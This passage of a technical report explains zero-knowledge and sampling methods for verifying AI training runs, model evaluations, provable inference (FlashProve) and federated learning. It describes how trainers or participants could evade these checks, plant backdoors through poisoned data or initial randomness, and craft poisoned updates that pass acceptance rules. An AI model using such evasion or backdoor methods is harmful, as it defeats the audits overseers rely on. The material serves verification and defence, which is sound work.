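*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, puts the overhead of such proofs at about 500,000 times the original computation. It relies on other ways for states to check on each other, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes. In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues replied that this overhead comes from the usual way of building the proofs. They estimate that their own design, which nobody has built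 in full yet, would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights.

### Where the two estimates come from

The figure of 500,000 comes from a rough calculation about running a model, not training one. The calculation, in a footnote to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, uses a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight language model, and counts that pass as one token. Ordinary software processed 668 tokens per second on the same kind of GPU, and 803 × 668 is about 536,000. But according to Xia and colleagues, the proof covered 2,048 tokens, which reduces the result to about 260.

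Proofs of training have a higher overhead than that. When Xia and colleagues timed LoRA fine-tuning, proving a step took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as running it, several times the slowdown the system's developers reported. Even at 5,000 times, proving a $100 million run would cost $500 billion. Baker and colleagues were therefore right that proving every operation is impractical at this scale, although the number they give doesn't support that conclusion.

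Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reach a low figure mainly by proving much less. The verifier picks some steps at random, as in replay, and then picks some of the numbers within them. The trainer reruns those steps itself and uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the selected numbers are right, so the verifier never sees the weights or data.

### What the trainer records

The record begins with a hash of the trainer's secret specification. The specification also fixes the order of the additions. The program that checks the proofs is public and works for any model. It takes the specification as a secret input and checks it against the hash. The verifier can work out the number of layers and the rough size of the model, but not its design. This would remove another objection by Baker and colleagues, that existing proofs reveal a model's architecture.

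During the run, the trainer publishes Merkle roots of six tensors, or arrays of numbers, for each layer at every step. The tensors are the layer's input and output, the output of its attention calculation, and the queries, keys and values that go into that calculation. Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model used for the cost estimates, has 126 layers, which makes 756 roots per step.

The trainer could still invent a consistent set of roots for a run that never happened and use its GPUs to train something else. An outside device therefore hashes the traffic between machines. In the stronger version, the device is a passive tap that the verifier owns. An attested network card would be easier to install, but the verifier would have to trust its maker.

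The tap uses SHA-256, which network hardware can compute quickly. The trainer computes its own roots with Poseidon, a hash designed for zero-knowledge proofs. One basic operation of Poseidon takes about 75 constraints to prove, compared with 7,500 for SHA-256.

### How the trainer answers a challenge

Once the record is final, the verifier selects a step, a tensor and some random entries in it. The rest of the check goes as follows:

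1. The trainer loads the saved weights for that step and repeats the calculation on its GPUs.
2. It gives the results to a zkVM, which treats them as unproved claims.
3. The zkVM checks that the selected entries, and the numbers used to compute them, belong under the published Merkle roots.
4. It recomputes each selected entry from those numbers.
5. If the entry was sent to another machine, the zkVM checks that the same value appears in the traffic the tap hashed.

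The resulting proof is about 200 kilobytes, and the verifier can check it in milliseconds.

For the recomputation, the zkVM has to follow the GPU's floating-point rules. It splits each number into a sign, an exponent and a string of significant digits, all stored as whole numbers so that they fit into equations. To multiply 12 by 2.5, it treats them as 1.5 × 2³ and 1.25 × 2¹. The equations require the exponents to add up to 4 and the digits to multiply to 1.875, which gives 30. Further equations line the result up with a running total, add the two and round the sum. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that each multiplication and addition needs about 90 constraints, within a range of 50 to 150. Functions such as ReLU are simpler because a table can cover all 65,536 possible values of a 16-bit number.

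This approach would remove the gap between the model the GPU trained and the fixed-point model in the proof. But it rules out Freivalds' test for matrix products. That test adds numbers in a different order from the GPU, so rounding would make it reject honest results. Instead, the zkVM has to repeat the sum for each entry in the GPU's order.

One matrix product from the 405-billion-weight model has 33.6 million entries. Each entry is a sum of 16,384 products and takes about 1.5 million constraints to check. At the assumed speed of one million constraints per second per GPU, a cluster of 1,024 GPUs would need about 13 hours to check every entry, or about 7 seconds to check 4,605 random ones.

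### The starting proof and running limits

The design also includes a proof at the start of the run. After the trainer has committed to its dataset, the verifier selects random records from it. The trainer runs one complete training step on those records, from the initial weights, and proves that it followed the specification. The trainer cannot prepare the answer in advance because it cannot predict which records will be chosen. The proof shows that the trainer can run the program described in the specification, but not that it keeps using that program afterwards.

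A third kind of proof enforces limits that the trainer declares in advance. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, and relies on companies to report their own totals. Under the proposal, the trainer would publish a limit before the run, and each step proof would update a counter:

*F*ₜ = *F*ₜ₋₁ + *F*(step),  with *F*ₜ ≤ limit

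*F*(step) is the number of operations in one step, which follows from the specification. If a step takes 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, the trainer can record at most 111,111 steps without exceeding 10²⁵ operations. The same method could cap the number of steps or rule out a type of training. With a public classifier and a random sample of records, it could also limit the share of the dataset that the classifier flags.

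The counter includes only the computation in the record, so a trainer that wants to stay under the limit would try to leave some out. If the weight matrices are larger than declared, their Merkle trees have the wrong shape. If the model has undeclared layers, the last declared layer no longer leads to the recorded loss. If the trainer runs unrecorded steps, the tap counts more exchanges between machines than the record contains.

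The verifier can detect undeclared data by opening the inputs of random steps. Suppose the trainer uses α times as much data as it declared. Each check then has a 1/α chance of hitting declared data, and *Q* checks all miss the extra data with probability α^(−*Q*). For a 99% chance of detection, the verifier needs two checks if the trainer used ten times the declared amount, seven if it used twice as much, and 49 if it used 10% more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only a computation limit costs $15,000 to $25,000.

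These checks are the most convincing use of the design, because it is hard to hide a lot of extra computation in a few steps. But they cover only clusters the verifier knows about. A trainer could do the extra training in a secret data centre, and Baker and colleagues treat the search for such sites as a separate task. A model small enough to train inside one machine would also produce no traffic for the tap to count.

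### What 4,605 samples can catch

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose 4,605 samples to make it almost impossible to miss errors in 1% of a tensor's entries. By the usual formula for random checks, the chance of missing them all is

(1 − 0.01)⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 8 × 10⁻²¹

The protection weakens quickly when the errors are rarer.

| Share of entries that are false | Chance that 4,605 samples miss them all |
|---|---|
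| 1% | 8 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 63% |
| One in a million | 99.5% |

To bring the chance of missing errors in 0.1% of entries back down to about 10⁻²⁰, the verifier needs 46,052 samples, which takes ten times as much work. A careful cheat could change a handful of entries and compute everything after them honestly, so that only those entries would fail a check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the other parts of their design help against such sparse errors, but they describe this as defence in depth, not a theorem.

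The 10⁻²⁰ figure also applies only to a tensor the verifier has selected. A verifier that selects 1,000 of 100,000 steps has a 1% chance of selecting a particular false step, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the method "detection-grade".

They compare their approach to the PCP theorem, a result in computer science that a suitably written proof can be checked by reading a few random places in it. But the theorem applies only to proofs rewritten so that any error spreads over much of the text, and a training record is not written that way.

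### Testing the cost estimate

The proposal includes an example of an audit for a $100 million run with 100,000 steps, at $2 per GPU-hour.

| What the trainer proves | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost of one | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
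| A whole step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The total of $326,000 is about 0.33% of the training budget, and the work would occupy the 1,024 GPUs for about a week. But the ten whole-step proofs would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a particular false step. Proving all 100,000 steps at the same price would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training, and would still check only a sample of the numbers in each step.

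Most of the estimated 2% to 10% overhead comes from making the arithmetic repeatable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this overhead on a 7-billion-weight model using eight GPUs, whereas Meta used 16,384 GPUs to train the 405-billion-weight model. They allow another 0.5% to 1.5% for computing the Merkle roots, although the method they describe currently adds 1.6% to 3.3%. They also warn that the assumed proving speed may be optimistic.

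Other parts of the estimate seem too low. The price of a whole step covers only one microbatch of 2,048 tokens, but a large run combines many microbatches before each update. The storage budget of about $50,000 a year pays for the weights from only the latest 100 steps, or 81 terabytes. Keeping the weights from all 100,000 steps would take a thousand times as much space and cost about $50 million a year at the same rate. The trainer could avoid this by recreating old steps from occasional checkpoints, which takes more computation, or by letting the verifier select steps to check from each stretch of training before the trainer deletes its weights.

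Hardware faults are a problem for honest trainers. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error, about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run of 10 million GPU-hours would have 100 to 1,000 such faults. If they fall in different steps, a verifier that checked 1,000 of the 100,000 steps in full would expect to find between one and ten. The verifier would need to tell these faults from cheating, and nobody has a reliable test for that yet.

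### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the backward pass of training, for a model with a million or more weights. They call such a proof the riskiest part of their plan. Their claim that nobody has done this seems to contradict zkDL and Kaizen, which proved training steps for networks with 10 million weights.

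Unlike the proposal, both of those systems use fixed-point arithmetic. Nobody has yet demonstrated a proof of the backward pass for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with gradients that match the GPU's floating-point results bit for bit. The earlier systems show that equations can describe a backward pass, but not that a zkVM can reproduce a GPU's rounding with an acceptable amount of computation. GPU types also differ in how they add and round, so for now engineers would have to build and test a separate set of equations for each one.

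Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that a fundamental obstacle here would force them to redesign the protocol. A government would therefore learn much more about the plan's prospects from a working proof for a million-weight transformer than from a refined cost estimate. The team hopes to have a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. That schedule depends on progress on 13 open problems, several of them outside cryptography.

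### Runs that the design does not cover

The tap can't yet provide the independent evidence the design needs. Software that connects GPUs splits tensors into packets and often sends partial sums instead of finished values, and the layout can change with the settings. Without an agreed way to match packets to tensors, the verifier cannot compare the tap's hashes with the trainer's roots. Baker and colleagues also list analysing tapped traffic as an unsolved problem. As of November 2026, Xia and colleagues knew of no published design that commits to tensors as they cross the network.

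The tap also misses traffic between GPUs in the same machine. Large runs often split each layer across those GPUs, so the verifier would have to rely on the trainer's account of what they exchanged.

The design covers the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, in which a small router network sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model. For these models, the trainer would also have to commit to the router's choices and prove that the router made them correctly.

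The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning after the initial training. The model generates its own training examples during this stage, so the trainer can't commit to them beforehand and would instead have to prove where each example came from and how it was scored. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and code, where a fixed rule can decide whether an answer is right. Runs spread over several data centres are also harder to verify, because different organisations may control the links that the verifier needs to watch.

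A proof of the initial training would still be useful, since later stages build on the resulting model. But it wouldn't show how the trainer produced the version people use.

### Mistakes in the checking program

Even in a complete system, a gap in the program that runs inside the zkVM could let a false claim through, just as a missing constraint can in a hand-written list of equations.

In 2026 Google published a zkVM proof that it had found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break a common type of encryption, without revealing the method. About two weeks later, in April, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof of an even better result, but the result was false. Its *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* reports that Google's original verification software accepted the proof, and that nobody could have told from the proof itself that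 the result was false. The cryptography worked as designed, but Google's program didn't check its secret input thoroughly enough. Google has fixed the program, and its own scientific claims are unaffected.

A program that checks training would face the same danger, because it relies on a secret specification and secret numbers that the trainer supplies. Its developers would also be under pressure to leave checks out, because every check inside a zkVM adds to the proving time. Trail of Bits suspects that this is why Google's program lacked one. Leaving out checks would save far more time in a program that verifies billions of multiplications.

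Trail of Bits was able to find the errors because Google had published its code and clear instructions. A government should require the checking program to be public and pay outside experts to attack it before relying on any proof. It should also require the trainer to keep the material behind past proofs, so it can prove the same steps again if someone later finds a mistake.

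## Proving facts about the finished model instead of the run

A trainer can follow the agreed algorithm exactly and still bias the model by trying many random seeds and keeping the one whose result it likes. A complete proof of training would not reveal this. Gefei Tan and colleagues raised this objection in 2025 and proposed proving that the finished weights are good, however the trainer found them. These proofs also take less computation, because the amount needed doesn't grow with the number of training steps. But the verifier learns little about where the model came from.

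### How a seed can bias an honest run

The one-weight model from earlier shows how the starting point can affect the result. Its best weight is 5, because 5 × 2 gives the right answer of 10. One training step moves a starting weight of 3 to 3.16 and a starting weight of 7 to 6.84. Both runs follow the algorithm, but the first model predicts 6.32 and the second predicts 13.68. After 50 steps, both weights are within about 0.03 of 5 and the starting point hardly matters. A trainer that picks the seed has the most influence when training stops early or when the model has many different good solutions.

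Suppose one seed in a hundred produces an outbreak model that misses most warnings for a particular town. A company that wanted to hide the town's outbreaks would need about 100 runs to find such a seed, and could then publish a valid proof of that run. So even a jointly generated seed needs a public record of every run the company starts.

### Proving that the weights are close to the best ones

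Tan's group called its alternative optimum vicinity. The trainer commits to the dataset and the weights, then proves in zero knowledge that the weights are within a stated distance of those that minimise the loss. Checking this doesn't require knowing the best weights, because the gradient gives an upper bound on the distance.

In the one-weight model, the loss is (2*w* − 10)² and its slope is 8*w* − 40. The slope is zero at the best weight, *w* = 5, and changes by 8 for every unit of distance from it. At *w* = 3.16 the slope is −14.72. Dividing its size by 8 gives 1.84, the exact distance from 3.16 to 5.

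The same reasoning works for any loss whose slope changes by at least some constant μ per unit of distance. Mathematicians call such a loss strongly convex. With many weights, the condition is that for any two sets of weights *w* and *v*,

(∇*L*(*w*) − ∇*L*(*v*)) · (*w* − *v*) ≥ μ‖*w* − *v*‖²

Here ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss over the whole dataset, and the vertical bars give the length of a vector. Let *v* be the best weights, *w*\*, where the gradient is zero. The product of two vectors is never more than the product of their lengths, so

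‖∇*L*(*w*)‖ × ‖*w* − *w*\*‖ ≥ μ‖*w* − *w*\*‖²

Dividing both sides by μ‖*w* − *w*\*‖ gives the bound:

‖*w* − *w*\*‖ ≤ ‖∇*L*(*w*)‖ / μ

The trainer therefore has to prove only that one gradient over the dataset was calculated correctly and that its length is below a limit. In the example, a limit of 0.08 guarantees a weight between 4.99 and 5.01, whatever the seed.

Logistic regression meets the condition if its loss includes a penalty of (μ/2)‖*w*‖² for large weights, which many developers add anyway to stop a model from fitting its data too closely. But a small μ requires a very small gradient. With μ = 0.001, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.01 requires a gradient shorter than 0.00001, so the proof needs fixed-point numbers with many digits. The trainer can still choose any weights within the permitted distance, so the verifier has to set that distance small enough that the choice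 doesn't matter.

Deep networks don't meet the condition. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and the input and right answer are both 1. Its loss is (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−1, −1) all give a loss of zero, so there is no single best point to be close to. The gradient is zero at all three points, but it is also zero at (0, 0), where the loss is 1. A small gradient therefore doesn't show where the weights are or even whether the model works.

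### A substitute for deep networks

For deep networks, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, replace the distance with a measure of how stable the model is. Sharpness is the largest rise in the loss that a small change to the weights can cause:

max *L*(*w* + *ε*) − *L*(*w*),  over all changes with ‖*ε*‖ ≤ ρ

Experiments have linked low sharpness to good performance on new data. But a single measurement of sharpness can miss a model that is sharp for only some of its data, or one whose weights lie in a small flat region next to a steep one. Tan and colleagues change the weights slightly several times in a row, using a small random batch each time, and record the sharpness after every change. Their method flagged overfitted and backdoored models that had passed tests of accuracy and ordinary sharpness.

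A zero-knowledge proof of this measure took 88.87 minutes for VGG-11, the image network used to test Kaizen. Tan and colleagues estimate that proving every training step over 150 passes through the data would take 118,671 hours, more than 13 years.

The measure is a useful warning sign, but a good score doesn't guarantee a clean model. Goldwasser and colleagues planted backdoors in simple models through the initial random numbers, and those models would pass any feasible test of sharpness. Their result also limits what optimum vicinity can guarantee. In one kind of model they studied, the trainer first draws random features and then fits weights to them. The backdoor is in the features, so it remains even if the fitted weights are the best possible ones.

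Tan and colleagues also assume that someone has authenticated the dataset. Without that check, a trainer could invent data that gives a harmful model a good score.

### Testing committed weights on texts the auditor picks

Many verifiers would settle for a trustworthy test score. But a trainer with secret weights runs the test itself, so it could report a false score or test a different model. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used zero-knowledge proofs to show that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated benchmark result. These proofs don't prevent a trainer that knows the questions beforehand from training the model on them.

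zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, has the auditor choose the test after the trainer has fixed the model:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure and the range of results it will accept.
2. The trainer turns the model's structure and the measurement into equations, and commits to the weights.
3. The auditor picks the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and proves the result layer by layer, using sumcheck and lookups.
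5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the result falls within the accepted range.

The usual measurement is the loss on predicting each next token. In published results that Liang and colleagues cite, further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. A drop of 0.33 means the model gives the correct next token about 1.4 times as much probability on average. If the outbreak company claimed to have adapted a language model to medical notes, the emergency agency could test the claim on notes the company had never seen. The auditor can also compare the loss for two groups of patients to check fairness, or measure it on one record. An unusually low loss on that record suggests the model memorised it.

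| Model | Time to commit to the weights | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion weights | 171 s | 41.0 s |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 206 s | 42.4 s |
| Llama, 1.1 billion weights | 138 s | 53.2 s |
| OPT, 1.3 billion weights | 175 s | 58.8 s |

For one text of 512 tokens on an A100 GPU, proving takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, and the auditor can check each proof in less than half a second. The trainer can reuse its commitment to the weights in later audits.

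Liang and colleagues estimated the times by timing the main operations separately, on made-up numbers of the right dimensions, and adding them up according to the size of each model. They interpolated some of the times from measurements at other sizes. They didn't time a complete proof, which could take longer. The GPU also has to be free of other work, because sharing it made some tests up to 70 times slower. If the time grew in proportion to the number of texts, testing a 1.3-billion-weight model on 1,000 admission notes would take 11 to 16 hours, which is manageable for a model that an agency will use for years.

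zkLLMPoT proves nothing about a model's training history, although the "PoT" in its name stands for "proof of training". Its equations leave out the backward pass and the optimiser, so the proof would be equally valid if the company had stolen the weights. Liang and colleagues compare its speed with Kaizen's, but the comparison is of little use to a buyer because Kaizen proves training steps, while zkLLMPoT proves one evaluation of a finished model. The researchers warn readers not to treat a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

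### Asking questions about the data later

An auditor may not know what to ask until after training. For example, a rightsholder might discover years later that its photographs were in a popular dataset. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, which is designed for such cases and combines a proof of training with proofs about the data and the model.

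In the first stage, the trainer publishes a commitment to every record and sorts the commitments into a fixed order. A public source of random numbers then determines the order in which the model sees the records, so the trainer can't bias the result by choosing that order. The trainer proves each training step, starting from random weights or a public model, and publishes a commitment to the final weights.

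In the second stage, anyone can propose a function *F* that takes the data and weights as input. The trainer computes *F* and publishes the answer with a proof that it used the committed data and weights. For example, *F* could check whether the dataset contains a particular image, or whether a social network's recommendation model suppresses certain posts. The trainer doesn't have to prove the training again for each new question.

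The answer depends on how the auditor writes *F*. A function that checks for exact copies would miss a cropped photograph, and one that checks for similar images would need a threshold that both sides accept.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of an audit at as little as $10 for a simple recommendation model and $108 for an image classifier. Precision accounts for much of the computation. Proving a training step on one image took 47.5 seconds at a fixed-point scale of 4,096 and 328 seconds at 32,768. Accuracy depends on the rounding method as well as the scale, and rounding to the nearest unit instead of always rounding down improved it by up to 11%.

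These models are far smaller than current language models, and ZkAudit reveals their structure. It also doesn't protect against a trainer who puts harmful records in the dataset. An auditor who suspects a certain kind of record can write a function to look for it, but would miss a kind they didn't expect.

### When rounding undermines a proof

A test covers only the inputs in it, but some proofs cover a whole range of inputs. A bank could ask for proof that no change to the last digits of a loan application would turn the model's refusal into an approval. Such a proof would rule out the backdoor in Goldwasser and colleagues' example, at least for that application.

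One way to prove this is interval analysis. It replaces each input with a lower and an upper limit, then works out limits for every later value in the network. If the upper limit on the final score is below the approval threshold, no input in the range can lead to approval.

The mathematics assumes exact numbers, but the proof systems round them. *Azkaban* (Baluta, 2026) reports that earlier protocols did not account for this rounding, so a verifier could accept a certificate for a property that the model doesn't have.

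Suppose a score is the sum of 100 terms, each with an upper limit of 0.004, so the score could be as high as 0.4. If the proof rounds each limit to the nearest hundredth, every limit becomes zero, and so does the upper limit on the score. A model with an approval threshold of 0.3 would then pass, although some inputs exceed the threshold. Always rounding upper limits up is safe, but here it raises the upper limit on the score to 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the proof would fail even for a model with a threshold of 0.8, which no input could reach.

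Azkaban, the system described in September 2026, accounts for rounding in its limits and has its own methods for sums of products and for division. It proves fairness up to about a hundred times faster than the best earlier protocol. It is the first system to prove in zero knowledge that small changes to an input can't alter the result. It handles standard feed-forward networks and the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

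Many honestly trained networks would fail such a test, because small, carefully chosen changes can often fool them too. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean that the model has a backdoor. A bank could still insist on a model that passes, or have a person review the applications for which the proof fails.

### Checking which model is answering

A proof about a committed model is of little use if the company deploys a different one. An agency that receives the weights can check them against the commitment, but one that can only query the model over the internet needs proof that the committed weights produced the answers it receives.

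In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a routing service might substitute another model to save money, or an attacker might tamper with the replies, and that customers can't reliably detect either from the quality of the text. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights and later proves that those weights produced a given reply. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply, without seeing the weights.

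Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. The model is a mixture of experts that uses about 17 billion weights for each token, and *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the proving work depends on this smaller number. FlashProve also loads the weights a few layers at a time, so one GPU is enough.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
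| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, which covers about 16 million requests |
| Proving speed on one H100 GPU, 24 requests at a time | About 110 tokens per second |
| Proving speed, one request at a time | About 17 tokens per second |
| Size of proof for a 1,024-token request | About 19 MB |
| Time to check a proof on an ordinary processor | 17 seconds |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | 70 to 95 times as much |

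Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve runs at 110 tokens per second, so it needs about nine seconds for the same number.

An overhead of 70 to 95 times is too high for every reply, but a customer could ask for proof of a random one in a thousand. That would add 7% to 9.5% to the provider's GPU time. FlashProve generates its proofs after the model has replied, so the provider wouldn't know in advance which replies the customer would choose. 300 checks would give a 95% chance of catching a provider that substituted another model in 1% of its replies. The provider would have to sign each reply when sending it, so that it couldn't later claim to have sent something else.

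Current commercial services can't use FlashProve without large changes. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) lists several limits:

- The prompt and reply together can be no longer than 1,024 tokens, much less than commercial models handle.
- The model has to use integer arithmetic.
- The model always has to choose the most probable next token, whereas many services pick at random among the likely ones.

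Descriptions of the prototype also differ on how much of a reply one proof covers. Razzaq describes a proof that the model produced the tokens in the reply, while Radar Digital reports that each proof verifies one token calculated from a context of 1,024 tokens. If Radar Digital is right, most of the 110 tokens per second are text the model reads rather than writes, and fully checking a 200-token answer would take 200 proofs, about half an hour of GPU time and nearly 4 gigabytes of data. A customer would need to know which description is correct before estimating costs.

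The software could also contain mistakes like the one Trail of Bits found in Google's program. Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. But the team doesn't promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the working code all match (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The release includes a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. The program that generates the proofs has no formal checks. An error there shouldn't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak information about the weights.

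Linking FlashProve to an audit would take more work because zkLLMPoT uses a different type of commitment and each system converts the weights to integers in its own way. The emergency agency would therefore need evidence that the model it audited and the model answering its queries come from the same weights. Engineers could avoid this problem by designing both proofs around one commitment and one integer version of the model.

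### Backdoors and unlicensed data

Suppose the outbreak company has used patient records without permission and planted a backdoor that suppresses the warning whenever an admission note contains a certain phrase. The table compares a proof of every training step with a zkLLMPoT-style proof of the model's loss on texts the auditor picks.

| Problem | Proof of every training step | Proof of the loss on chosen texts |
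|---|---|---|
| The company planted the backdoor by falsifying a step | Reveals it | Misses it unless a test text contains the phrase |
| The company planted the backdoor with poisoned records | Misses it | Misses it unless a test text contains the phrase |
| The committed dataset includes unlicensed records | Reveals them if the company also answers questions about the dataset | Gives a hint if the model memorised them |
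| An earlier model learned from unlicensed records | Misses them | Gives a hint if the final model still remembers them |
| The model works poorly on new patients | Misses it | Reveals it |

A proof of the loss can't reveal more than an honest, open test of the same model on the same texts, but it removes the need to trust the company's reported score. Queries alone may never expose a backdoor, so a company that keeps the trigger phrase secret can pass any number of these tests. A proof of every training step rules out falsified steps, but the training data could still contain poisoned records.

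A proof about the dataset can give a definite answer about whether a model was trained on unlicensed data. If a function like those in ZkAudit finds no match for a hospital's records, those records weren't in the dataset that produced the model, at least not in a form the function recognises. The model's loss on the records is weaker evidence, whether it is high or low. The model might predict a note well because hospitals use the same standard wording, or badly even though the company trained on it once. A company that expected the hospital to check could also train the model to predict those notes badly before committing to the weights.

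But only the loss test can detect traces of records used before the proved run began. If the company started from a language model that someone else had trained on the hospital's notes, neither the proof of training nor the search of the dataset would reveal this, and an unusually low loss on those notes might be the hospital's only clue.

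## Training one model across several organisations

Several organisations can train one model together without putting their data in one place. In federated learning, each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changes, called an update, to a coordinator that combines everyone's updates. In split training, each organisation holds some of the model's layers, or supplies some of the hardware, and passes intermediate results to the next. More parties can cheat in these arrangements than when one organisation trains alone, and most of them joined because they don't want anyone to inspect their data.

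Suppose three regional health agencies, A, B and C, won't give the outbreak company their patient records, but agree to federated training with the company as coordinator.

### What each party could falsify in a federated round

Federated training repeats the same round many times.

| Step | How someone could cheat |
|---|---|
| The company sends out the current model | It sends different versions to different agencies |
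| Each agency trains on its own records | The agency alters or invents records |
| Each agency sends its update | It skips the training, reuses an old update or makes one up |
| The company combines the updates | It leaves some out, replaces them or changes their weight |
| The company sends back the new model | It sends a model that doesn't match the combined updates |

The agencies can compare hashes of the models they receive to catch the company sending out different versions. The other kinds of cheating are harder to detect. A single agency can also do a lot of damage if the company simply averages the updates. If A and B both send 1 for some weight and C wants the average to be −5, C sends −17.

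*Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a government coordinates several banks that train a money-laundering detector, and each bank proves that it trained correctly. The test results below come from experiments in which researchers set up the participants, so the results don't show which checks a working consortium of banks or hospitals uses.

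### How masks hide the updates

Keeping the records at each agency doesn't fully protect them, because someone who sees an agency's update may be able to infer facts about those records. Secure aggregation addresses this by letting the company learn only the sum of the updates.

In a common version, each pair of agencies agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One agency adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. In this example, A and B share the mask 10, A and C share 25, and B and C share 31. The arithmetic wraps round at 100, so −58 becomes 42.

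| Agency | True update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 10 + 25 | 39 |
| B | 7 | − 10 + 31 | 28 |
| C | −2 | − 25 − 31 | 42 |

The three numbers add up to 109, which wraps round to 9, the same as 4 + 7 − 2. Each number on its own looks random to the company.

If C loses its connection before sending anything, its masks no longer cancel. The company gets 39 + 28 = 67, but the two remaining updates sum to 11. To prevent this, the agencies give each other pieces of their secrets beforehand, so those still online can reconstruct the missing masks.

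Masks offer limited privacy in a group this small. If A and B work together, they can subtract their own updates from the total of 9 and learn C's.

The masks also hide cheating. If C submits 40 instead of −2, it sends 84, which looks just as random as 42. The total rises to 51, and nobody can tell which agency caused it. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality, and that zero-knowledge proofs can check the updates.

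### Proving that a hidden update is within bounds

A simple check on an update is to limit its size. *ByzSFL* (2025) points out that encryption makes this check harder to apply, because the coordinator can't see the update to measure it. Each agency therefore has to prove that its update is within the limit.

Suppose the limit is −8 to 7. Each agency adds 8 to its update, which gives a number from 0 to 15, and commits to the four binary digits of the result. For C, −2 becomes 6, or 0110. C then proves three things in zero knowledge:

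- Each digit *b* satisfies *b* × (*b* − 1) = 0, so it is 0 or 1.
- The digits add up to the committed update plus 8.
- The masked number contains that same update.

An update of 40 would become 48, which doesn't fit in four binary digits, so C couldn't produce a valid proof. Real systems usually limit the update's largest entry or its length as a vector.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which cheating participants can affect the sum only by misreporting their own values within the permitted range. Each participant encrypts its update, and the server adds up the encrypted updates. A second, much smaller aggregation combines the participants' keys into one that decrypts only the total. Computing each sum takes three rounds of messages, while the best earlier system takes 9 to 13 with 1,000 participants. Fewer rounds save time because the server has to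 wait for slow participants in each round.

Ma and colleagues assume the server follows the protocol, though it may try to learn the participants' data. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover a company that announces a false sum. In their tests, they also assume that at most 5% of participants cheat, which is less than one agency in a group of three.

In *SLVR* (2025), several servers jointly check the updates without seeing them. They reject any update whose length exceeds a set multiple of the median length. They also measure how each update changes the model's accuracy on validation data, and drop the highest and lowest scores so that a few dishonest testers can't decide the result.

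### What a bounded update can still do

Even if submissions must be between −8 and 7, C can submit 7 instead of −2 and double the total from 9 to 18. In a real model, an attacker can also choose which weights to change, so an update of normal length can do more harm than usual.

*OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this against the acceptance rules of several earlier systems. The attacker knew each rule and looked for an update that would pass it and turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The table gives the highest success rate across seven attack strengths.

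| Acceptance rule | LeNet, images | BERT, text | Qwen3, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 90% | 35% |
| RoFL, limit on length | 90.5% | 33.5% | 7% |
| RoFL, limit on largest entry | 99.5% | 37.5% | 32% |
| EIFFeL | 89.5% | 32% | 7% |
| RiseFL | 98% | 34.5% | 12.4% |
| OPFL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures probably overstate the danger from a single participant, because the attacker's update was applied without honest updates to dilute it. The researchers also reimplemented the rival rules instead of running the full systems. Even so, the results show that a limit on update size alone is weak protection, particularly for the small image network.

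### Making the coordinator prove its work

The agencies could instead let the company see their updates so that it can reject suspicious ones. They would then require the company to prove that it combined the rest correctly.

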